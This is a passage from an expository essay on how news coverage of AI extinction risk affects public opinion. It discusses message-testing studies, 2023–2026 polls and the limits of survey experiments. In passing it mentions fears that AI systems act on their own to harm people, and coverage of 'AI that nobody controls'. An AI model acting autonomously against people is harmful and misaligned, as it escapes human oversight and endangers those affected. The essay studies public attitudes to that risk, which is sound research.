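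Linking can miss real effects, though. Two people who use the same news site every day get the same score, even if one skips every article about technology. Random errors of this kind make an effect look smaller than it is. If half the variation in a simple exposure score is error, a true effect of 0.10 will appear as about 0.05, which is hard to tell from zero in a survey of this size. The method also works only if people get different news. If all 11 outlets had frightened their readers equally, comparing those readers would have shown no effect.

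Dubèl and colleagues also searched only for articles that mentioned ChatGPT, so they missed articles about AI and extinction that did not. Since they found no panic, they could not test whether news coverage causes one. They suggest that a panic might still come, because earlier panics often concerned children, who were probably not using ChatGPT much in 2023.

In September 2026, concern about AI rose quickly and many people blamed the companies. This reaction was a panic only if it also exaggerated the danger, which depends partly on how dangerous AI is. Someone who agrees with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent would think the public was still too calm.

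### Which warnings make people want to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages about AI would lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. The messages covered jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

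In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving everything a high score. Jobs ranked first, children second, and existential risk last.

Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method also measures only relative strength, so one theme would still come last even if all six moved people to act. Each theme had three messages, so the wording of each one matters too, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the overall score for mental health.

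They explain the result by arguing that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to something they have never experienced. Weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk, although they could also kill enormous numbers of people. This may be because readers can picture a weapon, whereas Chuan and colleagues found that news about AI's threat to human existence was usually vague.

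Google searches fit the idea that people respond to concrete harm. Search interest in "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, then rose in late August 2025 after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. The timing cannot prove that the reports caused the increase, but the suicides they covered involved children, and Dubèl and colleagues had expected any panic to centre on children.

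The message test's organisers want the public to demand regulation and were looking for the most persuasive way to achieve that, so their results do not show which risks deserve the most coverage. They collected their data almost a year before Coxon's post, which drew a far larger audience than earlier warnings. The size of that audience does not refute them, because they had predicted that a bold message about extinction would catch people's attention but fail to move them to act. A fair test would count petitions and letters to politicians rather than views.

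### Polls before and after the warnings

Polls from September 2026 found that most Americans were concerned about AI risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported another poll, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

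A single poll cannot show that the warnings changed anyone's mind. Landymore (2026) reported a Politico poll for Futurism under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. "Now" implies a change, but showing one would require an earlier poll with the same question. "Terrified" is also too strong for people who told a pollster that AI could destroy humanity, since someone can believe that without being afraid.

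Questions that pollsters repeat in the same words are more useful. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 percent were concerned. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November, the figure was 43 percent. Public concern had not risen despite months of news about the risk of extinction from AI, including a widely reported statement, signed by leading AI scientists and chief executives, that compared this risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

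British opinion was just as steady that year. During the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, when apocalyptic warnings were again on front pages, 18 percent of Britons said AI first made them think of risks to humanity's survival, while 50 percent thought first of everyday life, including jobs. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* describes these figures as essentially the same as in its previous poll.

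YouGov and Quinnipiac asked different questions, so the gap between their results, 43 percent and 73 percent respectively, does not show that fear soared. YouGov asked whether AI "will cause the end of the human race", while Quinnipiac asked about systems that could "potentially threaten" survival, which more people will naturally worry about.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Because the comparison covers three years, it cannot show how much of the increase came after the September warnings. YouGov had already found in 2025 that Americans were becoming more pessimistic about AI's effect on society.

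Both groups had lived through the same events, though they may have seen different news coverage. The difference between them suggests that political loyalties affect how people receive a warning. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a gap between the parties in a poll taken from September 18 to 21, a few days after Trump called the danger a hoax. In that poll, 53 percent of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. Part of this gap must be older than Trump's posts, since liberals' concern had been growing for other reasons too. In Britain, where Trump's opinion presumably matters less, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the warnings.

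Quinnipiac asked one question both in March 2026 and in September, after the warnings. In September, 53 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, "little changed" from March. This is the closest thing to a test of the distraction argument outside an experiment, and it agrees with Hoes and Gilardi. Weeks of news about extinction did not noticeably reduce people's concern about their own lives. But the summer's hacking incidents might have increased concern while the extinction stories reduced it, leaving the total stable.

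Americans were also more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52 percent) than about AI agents doing so by themselves (33 percent). The September coverage was mainly about AI that nobody controls, so the public evidently did not adopt its priorities.

### Why weeks of coverage may work differently

Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of five headlines in one sitting. September's audience saw the same warning many times over several weeks, and repetition could make a large difference. Suppose one batch of headlines raises concern by 0.28 points and half of any increase fades within a week. With a new batch every week, the total increase would approach:

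0.28 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.56

That is twice the effect of a single batch. If the effects never faded, concern would keep rising with each batch until it reached the top of the scale. But people could also get used to the warnings, in which case each batch would raise concern less than the one before.

The control group had also been exposed to extinction stories, since by 2024 its members had lived through a year of open letters and summits. The experiments therefore measured what five more headlines add to what people had already heard. The first such stories may have had a larger effect, which no experiment in 2024 could detect.

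Outside an experiment, people also choose what to read, and they hear opposing views. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read five headlines that all had the same slant. In September 2026, people heard Hubinger's warning, the president's ridicule and their friends' opinions, often on the same day. The warning also came from named employees of the company concerned, who may be more convincing than a headline rewritten by ChatGPT. Some of these differences could weaken the effect of real coverage and others could strengthen it, so the experiments could overstate or understate that effect.

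These experiments compared types of danger, or good news with bad. None tested stories about product launches and safety work. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on attitudes to AI and found that about one in eight used a survey experiment. Most of the publications dealt with AI in general or with particular uses, such as health care and security.

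Researchers could run such an experiment with the four opening sentences about Tansy, the chatbot from the invented company Orrin Labs. They would show each group of readers one of the sentences, then ask whether outsiders had tested Tansy and for how long. Outsiders had it for eight weeks and the system card was three weeks late, so the researchers could count how many readers held a false belief. If many readers of the race story thought the testers had only a few days, the story would have misled them without stating anything false. A fifth group could read a version that mentioned both the eight weeks and the missing card, to see whether one more clause prevented the mistake.
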